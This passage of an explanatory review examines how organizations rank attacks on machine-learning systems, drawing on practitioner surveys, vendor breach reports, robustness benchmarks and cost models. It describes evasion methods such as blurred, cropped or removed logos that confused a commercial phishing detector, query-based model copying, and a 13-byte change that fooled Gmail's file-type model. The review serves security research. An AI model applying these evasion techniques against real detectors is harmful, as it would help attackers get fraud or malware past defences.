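No respondent described a stolen model, but the survey may have missed some thefts. The question asked about "circumvention", which is an odd word for theft, and only about the most severe case, so respondents who had seen several incidents could describe just one. An owner might also never notice that someone had copied a model through queries, because the original would still work as before.

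In the survey, organizations' broad concerns matched the incidents they had experienced. Data and ordinary security were the biggest concerns and also account for ten of the 15 incidents that can be classified. Concerns about specific attacks on machine learning did not match experience. People named poisoning more often than evasion but had seen slightly less of it, and they rated model stealing about as relevant as membership inference, though nobody reported an incident of model stealing.

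The researchers tested the idea and found that having experienced a circumvention did not predict concern about any of the attacks. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the group was small and included people whose only experience was something like a cryptocurrency miner, which would not give them a reason to worry about membership inference. They also found that an organization's size, field and how long it had used machine learning did not predict who had experienced a circumvention.

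Two other things did predict concern. People who thought an attack likely in the next 12 months rated poisoning and evasion as more relevant, though only 17.2% rated that risk high or very high and about half rated it low or very low. The 40 people who knew adversarial machine learning also rated all five real attacks higher than the other 99 did, with an average of 2.65 for evasion compared with 1.73. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, since people who do not know a subject are more likely to leave a rating blank. The rest could arise because knowledge raises concern or because worried people study the subject.

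Respondents who had seen a circumvention reported more safeguards, such as incident response plans and security testing. They may have added these after the incident, or the safeguards may have helped them notice it.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The 12 professionals in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* answered a ten-minute online survey. The researchers recruited some of them at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity, so the answers may be considerably older than the 2026 paper. Five of the 12 had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. Eight who had experience with neural networks chose the attack that best described what someone could do to a neural network. Five chose poisoning, two chose altering the input and one chose reverse engineering the model. These answers don't show which attacks people fear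 most, because the question was about what is possible, and eight answers can support very little.

Concern in this group was associated with education and work experience in security, but not with a background in machine learning. This agrees with the earlier finding about knowledge and suggests that a survey's result depends partly on whether researchers recruit through security or machine-learning circles.

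Neither of these surveys asked about prompt injection, but *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) covers it in a study of one small company whose system uses a language model to read customers' emails and write market reports. The researchers used three published methods to find threats to the system, then asked seven of its developers which were most valuable to know about. The developers consistently named prompt injection, data poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information. Evasion and copying the model were also among the threats in at least one method, but the developers did not consistently name them.

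The developers could not have picked a supply-chain threat because none of the three methods produced one, even though the company got its language model from an outside provider. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues consider this a serious gap in the methods. They also caution that the developers had read a report on the methods but had not used them.

Supply-chain attacks rank much higher in surveys that ask what caused actual breaches. In HiddenLayer's (2026) survey of 250 IT and security leaders, 35% cited malware in public model and code repositories as a source of AI-related breaches, making it the most cited source. Nearly all respondents (93%) still relied on open repositories. The previous edition reported 45% for malware in models from public repositories, but the 2026 wording also covers code, so the two figures do not show a trend.

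HiddenLayer sells AI security, including a product that checks models before customers deploy them, so it has a direct interest in this result. It does not explain in its announcement how it found its respondents, or whether the 35% is a share of all of them or only of those with a breach. On its *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) web page, HiddenLayer claims that its research drew on more than 500 security professionals, twice the number in the announcement.

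IBM, another seller of security products, reported broadly similar findings. Its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) found that 13% of organizations had suffered a breach of their AI models or applications, most commonly through the supply chain. IBM's supply-chain category covered compromised applications, plug-ins and APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data), so it was much wider than the tampered models on Microsoft's list. A year later, IBM (2026) studied 602 organizations that had all suffered some kind of breach, and about one in five had suffered one involving their AI models or applications. The leading causes it listed were again compromised APIs, applications and plug-ins, now level with badly configured cloud services at 27% each.

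The most expensive incidents were different from the most common ones. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) puts the average loss at $6.07 million for model inversion and $5.89 million for prompt injection, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. Microsoft had asked which attack would affect an organization most, so cost is a closer comparison than frequency. Model inversion, which attacks the privacy of training data, ranks first by cost, whereas poisoning ranked first in 2020.

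Four out of five organizations were also assessing the risk of evasion attacks, according to ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*, an article on IBM's 2025 report. They could take evasion seriously enough to assess it and still rank other threats higher. IBM described such attacks as rare but potentially very damaging.

The independent evidence is mostly about how prepared organizations are. The UK government's *AI Cyber Security Survey Report* is based on telephone interviews, conducted in early 2024, with 350 businesses that were using or considering AI. Its stated aims were to learn about their technology, security practices and plans, and how businesses differed, not to rank attacks. The newer and broader *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), also from the UK government, covered businesses, charities and educational institutions in late 2025. It found that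 only about a quarter of the organizations using, adopting or considering AI had security practices to manage its risks. Rankings of attacks on AI by what people fear or have suffered therefore come mostly from small academic studies and from companies with a commercial interest.

### Incidents that nobody counts

All these incident figures are probably too low. In HiddenLayer's survey, 31% did not know whether their organization had suffered an AI security breach in the past year. In IBM (2025) only 8% did not know, perhaps because the questions and samples were different. NCC Group's *UK Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/2026 shows persistent risk* notes that the government's survey probably underestimates the problem, since it captures only incidents that organizations noticed and were willing to report.

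Many victims also withhold reports of breaches. In the HiddenLayer survey, 53% of leaders admitted doing so for fear of a backlash, although 85% favoured mandatory disclosure. This secrecy affects public incident records more than anonymous surveys, where the same people may be willing to disclose breaches.

Under-reporting can distort a ranking because it almost certainly affects some attacks more than others. Security teams have tools for finding malware and spotting intruders, but someone who queries a model to copy it, or to learn whose records it was trained on, can look like an ordinary customer. Surveys of incidents therefore tend to over-represent attacks through infrastructure and software relative to attacks through the model's own answers.

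### Which parts of the 2020 order held

Three attacks appear in both the Microsoft vote and the two later surveys that recorded people's choices:

| Attack | First choices, 2020 | Unprompted mentions, Grosse and colleagues | Choices in *Comparative Insights* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 | 7 | 5 | 22 |
| Model stealing | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Evasion | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |

Poisoning came first each time. None of the three results is strong alone, but together they are unlikely to be due to chance. If people were equally likely to choose poisoning or evasion, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 7 would occur about 0.8% of the time. The corresponding figure for poisoning and model stealing is about 1.6%. These figures are rough because the questions differed and none of the samples was random, and they don't show whether poisoning is the most dangerous attack.

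Model stealing lost its second place, with evasion slightly ahead of it in both later surveys, but the totals are practically equal. Counting the seven unprompted mentions of intellectual property could put theft well ahead, so it is unclear which of the two ranks higher.

How small, computed perturbations rank remains untested. The questions in both later surveys were about altered inputs in general, which are a broader and more practical threat, so evasion's better result does not show that anyone had become more worried about these perturbations.

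The zero for supply-chain attacks is the entry in Microsoft's 2020 table that looks worst in hindsight. The evidence against it comes from security vendors and concerns the causes of breaches rather than what organizations fear, but one of Grosse and colleagues' respondents raised the subject unprompted. The best-supported finding is that people who could answer in their own words mentioned ordinary security and data protection far more often than any attack designed for machine learning. This finding is missing from Microsoft's table because its list didn't include such answers.

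## Access, cost, law and responsibility as reasons for the ranking

When the 139 practitioners explained their ratings, many discussed whether an attacker could reach their data or inputs. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) measured that access in a second survey. The evidence on cost, law and responsibility comes mostly from interviews and inference, because none of these studies tested why organizations ranked one attack above another.

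### What outsiders can reach

The second survey had 271 respondents, most of whom worked directly with AI models or their data. The researchers recruited them between April and July 2023 through personal contacts, social media and online communities, and did not pay them. Most were in Europe or North America. The key questions were about what any "third party" could access. Employees and clients counted as insiders, so the figures leave out hostile customers.

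Outsiders could reach the training data in 6.6% of cases and the model itself in 7.7%. They could submit inputs in 39.5% of cases and see outputs in 49.1%. Most attacks need a particular combination of these, and the researchers counted those too:

| Attack | What an outsider needs | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion with the weights (white-box) | The model, and a way to submit inputs | 4.1% |
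| Evasion without the weights (black-box) | A way to submit inputs and see outputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing by query | The same | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | The same | 37.3% |
| Poisoning | The training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | The training data, and a way to submit inputs | 4.7% |

An outsider could therefore compute exact gradients against only about one system in 24, which is a good reason to discount the white-box attacks in much of the perturbation research. But access does not explain the rest of the ranking well. Poisoning, the attack that organizations named most often, was one of the hardest for an outsider to carry out directly. Black-box evasion and model stealing were possible about equally often, but model stealing got three times as many votes in 2020.

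Public data makes poisoning easier than it appears in the table. Among respondents who kept their training data closed, at least 42% took some of it from public sources, where an attacker could tamper with it before they collected it. One in ten took more than three quarters of their data from public sources.

Research papers on poisoning tend to assume a very powerful attacker. Grosse and colleagues used an existing review of 16 such papers. The attacks altered 10% to 30% of the training data in 13 of them and more in the other three. In 20 of 32 papers on backdoors, the attacks altered 10% to 30% of the data, and in the rest they altered less. Respondents typically took either none or a large part of their data from public sources, and they were least likely to take 10% to 30%.

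This comparison is a little unfair to the papers, since an attack that needs 20% of the data could also work where 60% is public. However, an attacker would rarely control all the public data a company collects, so the share they could alter is probably much smaller than the survey's figures. The papers' assumptions still look too generous, more for this reason than because the middle range is rare.

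The researchers made a similar comparison for the number of queries an attack needs:

| Queries an outsider could submit | Share of respondents | Black-box evasion papers | Model-stealing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 16% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 5% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 16% | – | – |

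Only about a quarter of respondents allowed more than 1,000 queries. Of the 40 model-stealing papers, 26 needed more than that, compared with only one of the 11 evasion papers. Query limits therefore hinder model stealing more than evasion, whereas the reverse would be expected if they explained why organizations ranked model theft higher.

All six attacks in the study applied to some real systems. Attribute inference, the sixth, uses a model's weights to infer a sensitive property of its training data, and outsiders could obtain the weights in about 5% of cases. Research on poisoning, backdoors and model stealing made overly generous assumptions, as did research on black-box evasion, so practitioners who dismissed evasion as unrealistic for that reason would have had to dismiss the others too.

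More than half of respondents worked with inputs of between 10 and 1,000 features. This matters for perturbations in particular, because their strength depends on the number of features. In the linear example from the first section, a computed change moves the score by ε × m × n, while a random change of the same size typically moves it by ε × m × √n. The computed change is therefore √n times as strong, which is about 390 times for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels but only ten times for a record with 100 features. Real models are not linear, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that attacks that work well on photographs may be less effective on a bank's customer records.

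### What a robust model costs

The main defence against small perturbations is adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried it in 2014, and Madry and colleagues developed it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Ordinary training looks for weights w that make the loss small on the examples as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst allowed version of each example:

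minimize over w the average of [ max L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Adversarial training attacks each example using the current weights, then updates the weights to classify the altered example correctly, and repeats this throughout training. Each step of the attack needs about as much computation as an ordinary update, so training with a ten-step attack takes roughly 11 times as much computation as ordinary training.

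The defended model also tends to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets an attack change each pixel value by up to about 3% of the range from black to white. An ordinary network on the list classifies 94.78% of the unaltered photographs correctly but none under attack. The network from the Madry paper scores 87.14% on unaltered photographs and 44.04% under attack, and the top-ranked model, from 2024, scores 93.68% and 73.71%.

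*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with stronger ordinary ones. RobustBench's leader makes about 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered photographs as the best ordinary model on CIFAR-10, which was 99.5% accurate. The leader's loss of ordinary accuracy looks like only about one percentage point on RobustBench's own list because the ordinary network there is much smaller and far from the best available. The leader also trained on 300 million extra synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs.

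Comparing a defended model with the best ordinary one exaggerates how much the defence reduces accuracy, since the two may have different designs and some of the ordinary models were trained on very large external image datasets. Bunzel therefore also compared models of the same or similar design. Defended models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet, and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. About half of these comparisons used a related design because the exact one had no available figure, and the averages include old defences. Still, only two defended models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, by at most 0.4 points.

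A company that accepts these drawbacks still gets limited protection. The leading CIFAR-10 model misclassifies about a quarter of the photographs under attack. The leading CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench correctly classifies about 75% of ordinary images and 43% of images under attack. These results apply only to attackers who stay within the perturbation limit.

Access control helps against several attacks. It keeps intruders away from training data, customer records and weights, and most companies need it anyway. *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 83 practitioners online between July and October 2020. Up to half had already implemented measures such as access control, general system security and monitoring of a model's inputs, but few had used adversarial training.

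Few companies had introduced delays between queries either, although this is a cheap and simple way to limit how fast someone can attack a model. In the 2023 survey, 16% of respondents allowed outsiders unlimited queries.

Raff and colleagues have argued that a company can also manage the risk of evasion without making its model robust. The cost of adversarial training therefore better explains why companies seldom use it than why they rank evasion low, since a company can fear an attack and still find the defense too expensive.

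### Who loses when an attack works

A leak of personal data has identifiable victims, and privacy laws hold organizations responsible for it. The best known of these laws is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and Boenisch and colleagues mention similar ones in Canada and California. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 practitioners at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. Several brought up the GDPR before being asked about privacy, and one said the company could not ignore security because of it. Data breaches came up in 11 of the interviews and membership inference in only three.

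The GDPR seems to have had much less effect on machine learning itself. Most of the 64 respondents to the 2020 survey who worked in the EU said it had not changed how they built models. The changes respondents described were mainly to general practices, such as storing data securely, controlling access to it, collecting less of it and anonymizing it. The law is therefore a plausible reason for organizations to fear leaks, but mostly leaks of files and databases rather than leaks through a model's answers.

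Model theft also has an obvious victim: the owner, who loses an advantage over competitors. Trade-secret law generally protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, which gives companies another reason to guard their models. One participant told Bieringer and colleagues that the company could have put its models on Android phones but didn't want anyone to steal them. This is better evidence of concern than a survey rating, because the company gave up a way to deploy its models.

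A misclassification often has no such victim. Models make mistakes every day without being attacked, and one participant thought an attack on the machine-learning part would just cause unexpected performance. But someone does lose money if a fraud detector approves a stolen card.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act also covers poisoning and evasion attacks, but it requires technical measures against them only "where appropriate". The Act's duties for high-risk systems will not apply before December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

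These reasons don't explain why poisoning ranked first, since poisoned training data has no obvious victim either. Poisoning may have ranked first because tampering with the data once can affect every later decision the model makes, whereas an altered input affects only one.

The trade-off becomes clearer with numbers. A defence is worth buying if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents, and the expected loss is the number of incidents per year multiplied by the loss from each. Suppose an online shop uses a model to spot fraudulent orders. All of these figures are invented:

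| Attack | Incidents per year | Loss per incident | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of customer data | 0.02 (one in 50 years) | $5,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Theft of the model | 0.01 (one in 100 years) | $4,000,000 | $40,000 |
| Fraudulent order altered to pass the model | 20 | $500 | $10,000 |

The shop would sensibly worry about leaks first, theft second and evasion last. This ranking depends mainly on how often evasion succeeds. At 200 altered orders a year, evasion costs as much as leaks. If someone sells a working recipe and 1,000 orders get through, evasion costs $500,000 and ranks first. Goodfellow objected that an error is worse when attackers can repeat it at will, and whether they can do so here decides the ranking.

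A survey question that leaves out likelihood, as Microsoft's did, can hide this. If the shop's manager considered only the damage from one incident, she would rank evasion last even with 1,000 successful frauds a year, because each would cost only $500.

Suppose that $30,000 a year of better access control would halve the losses from leaks and theft, saving $70,000. Adversarial training could easily cost as much. If the shop handles a million honest orders a year and the defended model makes one extra mistake per hundred, at $3 each, those mistakes cost $30,000. If the training halved the losses from evasion, it would save $5,000 a year if 20 altered orders would otherwise succeed, $250,000 if 1,000 would, and enough to break even if 120 would.

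This example favors adversarial training because it assumes a much smaller loss of accuracy than the averages Bunzel found, and because it assumes the fraudsters rely on small perturbations when they could change the order however they liked.

### Whose job it is

For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about what kept them from defending their models. They recruited through Upwork, a freelancing website, and did not mention security in the advertisement, so the sample probably wasn't limited to people who already cared about it. Nearly half of the participants did not know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had ever implemented a defence.

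Many participants did not know who was responsible for protecting the model. One said, "It's not my problem, actually," and thought it was the security programmer's job. Another left it to the security or IT staff. But a participant at a financial company said that his team had never worked on a project with the company's security team. Four of the 15 practitioners interviewed by Bieringer and colleagues also passed responsibility to someone else, such as a client or another team. Boenisch and colleagues found companies of all sizes in which nobody was responsible for model security.

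This division of labour makes it particularly hard to defend against poisoning. One team may collect the data, another train the model and a third run it, so poisoned data can enter in one department and do damage in another. Several data scientists told Mink and colleagues that they didn't know how their data had been gathered or what checks coworkers had made, and several assumed that internal data was safe.

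Participants also had little incentive to learn more. They mostly studied what a project, an employer or a degree required, which rarely included attacks on models. Their security training covered passwords and phishing. Some had no time for defences. One worked at a bank that needed accurate models to avoid losing money, and thought the security staff should adapt instead of the modellers. Another expected customers to accept lower accuracy if an attack could otherwise ruin the project.

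Ordinary security usually has a budget, a department and compulsory training, while defense against attacks on models often has none of these. This probably helps explain why respondents talked mainly about ordinary security and data protection when they answered in their own words. It does not explain why they ranked poisoning above evasion, because no one was responsible for defending against either.

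People also confused machine-learning security with conventional security. When Bieringer and colleagues asked about evasion, one participant replied that an attacker would have to know which keys the company used. Another said membership inference would require breaking in and logging on to the company's computer. A third thought poisoning would mean getting through Google's cloud infrastructure, and a fourth took "backdoor" to mean a malicious Python module.

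These answers add to the doubts about Microsoft's 2020 vote. If some of its respondents understood the terms in the same way, votes for "poisoning" could have been about intruders, and votes for "backdoored ML" could have been about compromised software, an option that officially got no votes. The confusion had limits, though, because participants treated model stealing and code theft as closely related but seldom connected membership inference with data breaches.

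### Judgement or unfamiliarity

Some practitioners ranked attacks on models low because they did not understand them. One participant in the study by Mink and colleagues worked for a company that offered its models to clients through an API. He did not see adversarial examples as much of a problem because he thought only someone who had broken into the company's internal systems could make them, but anyone who could query the API might have been able to. In the 2020 survey, 24% of respondents had never heard of any of the four attacks listed (poisoning, evasion, model inversion and impersonation).

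Unfamiliarity does not explain the order of the attacks well, however. The same respondents were about equally familiar with all four, although a sample of 83 could easily miss a modest difference. Most of them did not know the specialized defences for privacy and intellectual property, such as watermarking a model to prove ownership. Yet Microsoft's interviewees had ranked model stealing and attacks on privacy above adversarial examples, so people evidently did not need to know such defences to fear a leak or a theft.

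One reason to think the ranking reflected judgement is that seven of the 15 practitioners interviewed by Bieringer and colleagues questioned whether real attackers had the motive or the ability. One, who worked in medicine, could not see what anyone would gain by fooling the company's model. That doubt is reasonable, though what an attacker could gain depends on the application. Another participant dismissed poisoning because the company had not observed much of it. This is a weaker argument, because companies that do not monitor their models can miss attacks, and none of the participants in the study by Mink and colleagues monitored theirs.

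One participant, who worked in cybersecurity, had seen ordinary criminals exploit gaps in AI systems for semi-automated fraud, probably without having heard of adversarial machine learning. His experience supports the view that attackers seldom need sophisticated methods, but not that they ignore models.

Organizations also seem to defend their models more when they expect an attack. The clearest example is a defence contractor who told Mink and colleagues that his team saw attacks on models "all the time". He had specialist colleagues, and his team imposed security requirements even when clients did not ask for them. He understood why others held back, because the three or four experts needed could cost millions of dollars a year. In the earlier survey of 139 practitioners, Grosse and colleagues found that the amount of defence depended on whether people had experienced threats or expected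 to become a target.

That pattern is consistent with organizations judging the risks sensibly, but also with organizations learning only after an attack. If organizations had weighed the risks in advance, one might expect those with more security knowledge to give outsiders less access. In the 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues found no such relationship, though their strict statistical threshold could have hidden a weak one. They suggest that access may depend on other factors, such as a company's business model.

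The low rank of small perturbations was probably a sound judgement, even where the people making it knew little about them. The best evidence comes from well-informed people. The mostly Microsoft team that examined deployed products knew the attacks thoroughly and still concluded that small perturbations were not a significant concern. In the survey of 139 respondents, those from IT security companies also rated poisoning and backdoors above evasion. The conclusion doesn't extend to evasion in general, because respondents who knew adversarial machine learning rated it much more relevant than the others did.

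## How attackers have evaded classifiers in practice

Criminals do evade classifiers, but in the recorded cases they mostly used simple tricks rather than computed perturbations. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for exceptions. The idea came from a research seminar in July 2022, which Grosse opened with the survey of 139 practitioners. Apruzzese and colleagues recall that people from industry at the seminar kept saying "real attackers guess".

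### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

The team of academics and staff from Meta, Norton and the security firm Robust Intelligence first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two reports and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. Such a search can miss many incidents, since a news story about fraud would rarely use either phrase.

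They then obtained data from a security company that detects phishing pages, which are fake websites that imitate a bank or a shop to collect passwords. Its detector combines the results of several image classifiers, which identify logos, compare pages visually and look for forms, into a phishing score. If the score is clearly high or low, the system blocks or allows the page automatically. Otherwise a human analyst decides.

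For the 40 websites that phishers imitated most in July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results on 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of these pages for possible adversarial examples and stopped after finding 100, by which point they had viewed 4,600. The results for the other 4,500 were uncertain only because the pages differed from the detector's training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

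The researchers then worked out what might have confused the detector on each of the 100 pages:

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording | 6 |
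| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tactics. Blurring, cropping and stretching stop software from reading the company name in a logo, and phishers have used such tricks for decades. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) found the same weakness in a large test of other detectors. Removing the logo defeated detectors that rely on recognizing it.

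The company's detector was unsure about all 100 phishing pages and sent them to analysts, so the attackers' tricks prevented an automatic block but did not get the pages classified as legitimate. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), a study of how users perceive such pages, overstates this result when it describes the pages as having bypassed the detector.

### Why the absence of gradients is hard to prove

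The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its text. A blurred logo looks the same whether a phisher guessed that blurring would help or a program calculated it, and Apruzzese and colleagues concede that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. On their 2023 conference poster, they acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients and call for forensic methods to determine whether an attacker did.

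The sampling also made computed attacks harder to find. An attacker who could calculate the best change would keep altering the page until the detector allowed it with high confidence, and pages with confident scores never reached the analysts. The researchers judged pages by eye, but much of the literature concerns perturbations designed to be hard for people to see. Even if the researchers could have recognized every computed page, finding none in 100 would be compatible with a true share of up to about 3.6%. Since they could not, the sample gives no useful upper limit on that share.

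The argument from cost is more persuasive, since a phisher has little reason to hire someone who understands neural networks if a blurred logo works. Phishers also could not query this detector directly. To see how it classified a page, they would have had to subscribe to the company's product, publish the page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist.

Computing the perturbation may be the cheaper part of an attack, however. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said in a 2022 online discussion that the main cost is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious common mark. A defender who finds such a mark can block all of them at once. Berlin also pointed out that many attacks that were more common already got past detection and asked, "why prioritize this one?"

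Attackers also face layered defences, such as Facebook's system for stopping spam. It first checks whether a program or a person is acting, then whether the account is genuine, and then whether the account behaves like a spammer's. The content classifiers, which are the usual targets in research papers, come last. A blocked spammer typically cannot tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get different responses at different times. The first layer is designed to stop automated activity, including attacks that estimate gradients from hundreds of quick queries.

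Some researchers who use gradient attacks agree that such attacks are unlikely. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, tested models that detect intrusions in network traffic. They gave their simulated attacker full knowledge of the model as a worst case, but called such access "highly unrealistic" because outsiders can neither see nor query these internal systems.

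In their results across about 2,200 configurations, attacks succeeded more often as the number of input features grew from 30 to 123, although success dipped slightly between 12 and 30. The general trend agrees with the linear model of small perturbations in the first section and supports the suspicion that results from photographs exaggerate the danger to systems with few features.

### A contest won by people who knew web pages

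Contestants in a 2021 contest received ten phishing pages and seven detectors. They had to change the pages' code so that each page still looked the same in a browser but every detector put the probability of phishing below 0.1. They could see the detectors' scores, which most phishers cannot. They could send unlimited queries, though using fewer improved their ranking.

Four teams fooled all seven detectors with all ten pages. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, needed 320 queries. They had planned to copy the detectors first, which takes many queries, but when they saw that the leading team had used only a few hundred, they relied on their knowledge of HTML instead. The second team used 343 queries and the third, a single person, used 608. The fourth used 9,982 and probably automated much of the work.

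Research papers often measure the effort behind an attack in queries, and the winners' attack used the fewest. But they submitted their last pages on day 42, while the third-placed contestant had finished on day 12. That makes up to 84 person-days against 12, although the winners spent part of the time waiting to see what others did. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that query counts don't reflect the time and expertise an attack takes. The contest also shows that query limits are an incomplete defence, since skilled people needed only a few hundred well-chosen queries.

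Academic papers from the same period focused on different problems. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Of these, 52% considered evasion. Some 63% used images as test data, while only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection. One in five included experiments on a real system. More than a quarter never mentioned cost, and only three gave a cost in money.

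These numbers are striking because they come from security conferences, where one would expect more interest in malware than at machine learning conferences. Some of the papers did look beyond the model. In one, flat "phantom" figures of people made real autonomous cars stop, and the cars were working as designed.

### Eight "real-world" cases

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, checked whether the best-known examples were real attacks. They started with the case studies in MITRE ATLAS, the public catalogue of attacks on AI, and added some prominent papers that claimed to be practical. They counted an attack as real only if someone carried it out with malicious intent against an unwilling organization.

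| Target | What happened | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance's antivirus product | Malicious files passed as harmless | Outside researchers, who disclosed it |
| Proofpoint's spam filter | A copy of the model helped emails get past it | Outside researchers, who disclosed it |
| A face-recognition service | A badly configured server exposed its code and training data | Outsiders, who disclosed it |
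| A translation service | Queries produced a copy of the model | Academics |
| Face recognition | A printed patch on a hat hid the wearer's identity | Academics |
| Voice verification | A sound played during speech got an impostor accepted | Academics |
| A Chinese government tax system | Fake faces passed identity checks | Criminals |
| Google's search results | Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying them | A competitor, which denied it |

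Six of the eight were therefore research exercises or disclosures. Raff and colleagues classify the hat attack as poisoning and the voice attack as model inversion, but both attackers altered only an input, so both attacks were evasion by the definitions used here. That makes five evasion cases, and only the tax fraud was a crime.

Raff and colleagues, citing a 2021 article in *The Wall Street Journal*, say that the criminals in that case used stolen photographs and deepfakes (realistic fake video made with AI) to pass as other people and issue false invoices worth $77 million. The fraudsters used machine learning, but they forged a whole face instead of making a small change to their own, and no norm bound limited what they could submit.

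Raff and colleagues' sample is biased because it leaves out attacks carried out without an algorithm, such as the one on Tay, and cases with no independent details. The first exclusion removes the kind of tricks that phishers use. The eight cases therefore show that few algorithmic attacks had come to light by 2023, but they can't be used to estimate how common evasion was.

The Cylance case also relied on an older idea. The researchers took material that the product associated with trusted software and added it to malicious files. Spammers did something similar by padding emails with innocent words, a technique that had been in the literature since 2005.

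### When ordinary controls are enough

Raff and colleagues support their advice to manage without a robust model with a simple calculation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Let c be the cost of an error on an attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles anything else. Before counting the cost of training, the robust model is worth having only if

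c · p · (A − z) > (1 − p) · z

The left side is what the company saves on attacks, and the right side is what it loses through extra mistakes on honest inputs. If all errors do equal harm, c is 1 and the condition becomes p · A > z. A model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks in 1% of its inputs then meets the condition only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

Bunzel compared similar models on CIFAR-10 and found an average accuracy loss of 7.6 points. At 95% accuracy, and if all errors are equally harmful, such a loss would be worthwhile only if about 8% of all inputs were attacks. If an error on an attack is ten times as harmful, the break-even share falls to about 0.9%, which a fraud detector could plausibly face. The recommendation depends heavily on this ratio of harms, and Raff and colleagues accept that an attacker who moves money out of reach can make it very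 large. Their assumptions otherwise favour the robust model, since even the best defended models misclassify many images under attack.

The alternative is to reduce p. A company can require a payment card or a security key before letting anyone query a model, add handwritten rules, or retrain the model regularly so that an attack soon stops working. It can also have people check a random sample of decisions to get a rough upper limit on how many attacks are getting through. For the tax system, Raff and colleagues suggest registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key, which would have made the fake faces useless without any improvement to the face recognition.

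They also doubt that attackers with full knowledge of a model would bother to perturb its inputs. Someone with enough access to a hospital's systems to alter a scan undetected could more easily change the patient's record. Attacks that always worked with full knowledge succeeded a third of the time or less when tested under realistic conditions with imperfect knowledge.

Cylance was an exception because home users could install its product and reverse-engineer it at leisure. Raff and colleagues considered robust methods one of the few workable defences in that case. They also recommend them for governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build into their own products. They expect that once a company has fixed its ordinary security problems, attacking the model will become the easiest way in.

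Their ratings of the attacks reverse much of the order in the 2020 vote. They call poisoning unrealistic, or impractical for an attacker with full knowledge, and they call model theft and inversion mostly solvable by other means. Evasion by an attacker with partial or little knowledge is the only category they rate realistic. These ratings are their own judgements, not measurements, but they come from people who were arguing against spending money on robustness. So someone can dismiss small perturbations and still think evasion is more likely than poisoning.

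### Thirteen bytes in Gmail

Attackers sometimes have no easier option than gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case in Gmail, which checks email attachments with specialized scanners, such as one for PDF files. A model called Magika helps identify each attachment's file type, which determines the scanner it goes to. An attacker who fools Magika can send a malicious file to the wrong scanner and avoid having to deceive the right one.

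Google published the weights of Magika, its model for identifying file types, and Gmail used the same weights, so anyone could compute exact gradients for a model that protected real users. A team from Google and Google DeepMind tested attacks on seven common file formats, keeping every altered file valid. Changing 13 bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify the file in 90% of cases. Such a small change could work partly because Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of any file, however large.

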